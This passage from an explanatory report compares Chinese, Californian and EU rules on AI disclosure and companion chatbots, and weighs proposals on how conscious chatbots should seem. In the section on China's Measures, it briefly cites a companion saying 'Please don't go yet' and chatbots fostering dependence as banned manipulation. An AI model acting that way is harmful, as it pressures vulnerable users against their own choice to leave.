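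*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the conversation but replacing the single voice with several personas, using techniques from game design. The researchers hope this will expose users to more points of view and leave them to do more of the thinking. If two personas disagreed about a dose, the user would at least see that there was something to check. But giving each persona its own personality adds humanlike cues, and users might simply side with the one they liked. The researchers call for studies of how people respond to such interfaces.

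### Laws in China, California and the European Union

Governments have mostly required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Three sets of rules now in force differ in how much more they require.

| Rule | In force since | What providers must tell users | Limits on what the chatbot writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures on humanlike interaction services | 15 July 2026 | That they are dealing with an AI, plus a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use | No fostering of dependence, emotional manipulation or attempts to stop users leaving |
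| California's SB 243 on companion chatbots | 1 January 2026 | That the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Safeguards against self-harm content and, for minors, sexual content |
| Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | That they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious | None |

China's Measures come closest to regulating humanlike text. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't offer such interaction. A chatbot that states the wrong drug dose in a friendly tone would therefore often fall outside the rules.

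Within that scope, providers may not pander to users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, so a companion that answered "Please don't go yet" could break the rules. But the Measures don't ban "I" or "I was worried", and they require some warmth, because a provider that notices extreme distress must generate calming text and encourage the user to seek help. Fines reach 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation harms someone's life or health.

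Latham & Watkins' summary applies the two-hour reminder to users who show signs of dependence, but City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text applies it to anyone who uses a service continuously for that long. According to Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone*, the proposal would have required services to remind users every two hours that they were dealing with an AI. The final version instead requires a message about the time spent, and reserves repeated AI notices for users who seem to be growing dependent.

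California's law requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" that a companion chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", according to the enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The duty applies only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking they were talking to a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply that test. Companies have reason to be cautious because people can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

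According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to notify every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, and to take steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use. Legislators kept the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows to be minors, and dropped the general duty to prevent chatbots from encouraging more use.

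In the European Union, providers must design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with an AI by the first interaction at the latest. The European Commission's guidelines include AI companions and robotic pets, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The rule exempts some law enforcement systems and cases where the user's situation makes it obvious that they are interacting with an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm CMS.

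No published study seems to have tested these notices in the form the laws require. The experiments suggest that they will help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person. In the student friendship exercise, people felt less close to a partner labelled as an AI. But most people who use ChatGPT or a companion app already know it is an AI. The participants in the British trial also knew, so they would have learned nothing new from a notice, yet a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot still made them somewhat more inclined to think AI was conscious. A company could also comply with "I'm an AI, but I'm always here for you", which adds a humanlike cue to the disclosure.

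### How conscious a chatbot should seem

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants developers to go beyond disclosure. In an August 2025 essay, he argued that companies could soon build AI that seems conscious by combining existing abilities, such as fluent language, long memory and a consistent personality. He saw no evidence that such a system would be conscious, but he feared that many people would believe it was, become attached to it and campaign for its rights, to the detriment of people and animals who can suffer. He proposes building AI that doesn't claim to have experiences, to feel emotions such as guilt and jealousy, or to want to go on existing.

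The British trial supports part of his concern, but it is less clear that his remedy would prevent overtrust. In the experiment with population questions, people who relied more on ChatGPT tended to credit it with intelligence rather than feeling. Users might therefore feel less sympathy for a chatbot that never mentioned guilt, but still believe it just as much when they shouldn't.

In a 2025 paper, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo propose a more general principle, the Emotional Alignment Design Policy. It holds that an artificial system should prompt emotional reactions that suit its actual capacities and moral status, meaning whether and how much its interests matter for their own sake. A designer can make people care too much, as when a user gives up sleep to comfort a program that feels nothing, or too little, as when a system that can suffer is given a bland manner.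 A design can also prompt the wrong kind of reaction, for example if a system in distress seems cheerful.

If today's chatbots have no feelings, both proposals lead to much the same text. They would differ if a future system did have feelings. A permanent ban on expressing them would then hide something users ought to know, whereas designers following Schwitzgebel and Sebo's policy would make the system more expressive. To follow that policy, however, designers have to know a system's moral status, and experts disagree about how to find out, a problem Schwitzgebel and Sebo acknowledge. Suleyman's rule is easier to follow because developers can apply it without settling that question, but it protects only against the mistake of caring too much about a system.

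A policy meant to shape users' reactions also has to allow for differences between users. In the ten-country experiment, people in some countries found the chatbot much more humanlike than people in others, though part of that gap may reflect differences in how they use rating scales. If the differences are real, the same sentence could prompt too much concern in one country and a suitable amount in another, though the model's moral status is the same in both. Developers would then have to test their wording in each country.
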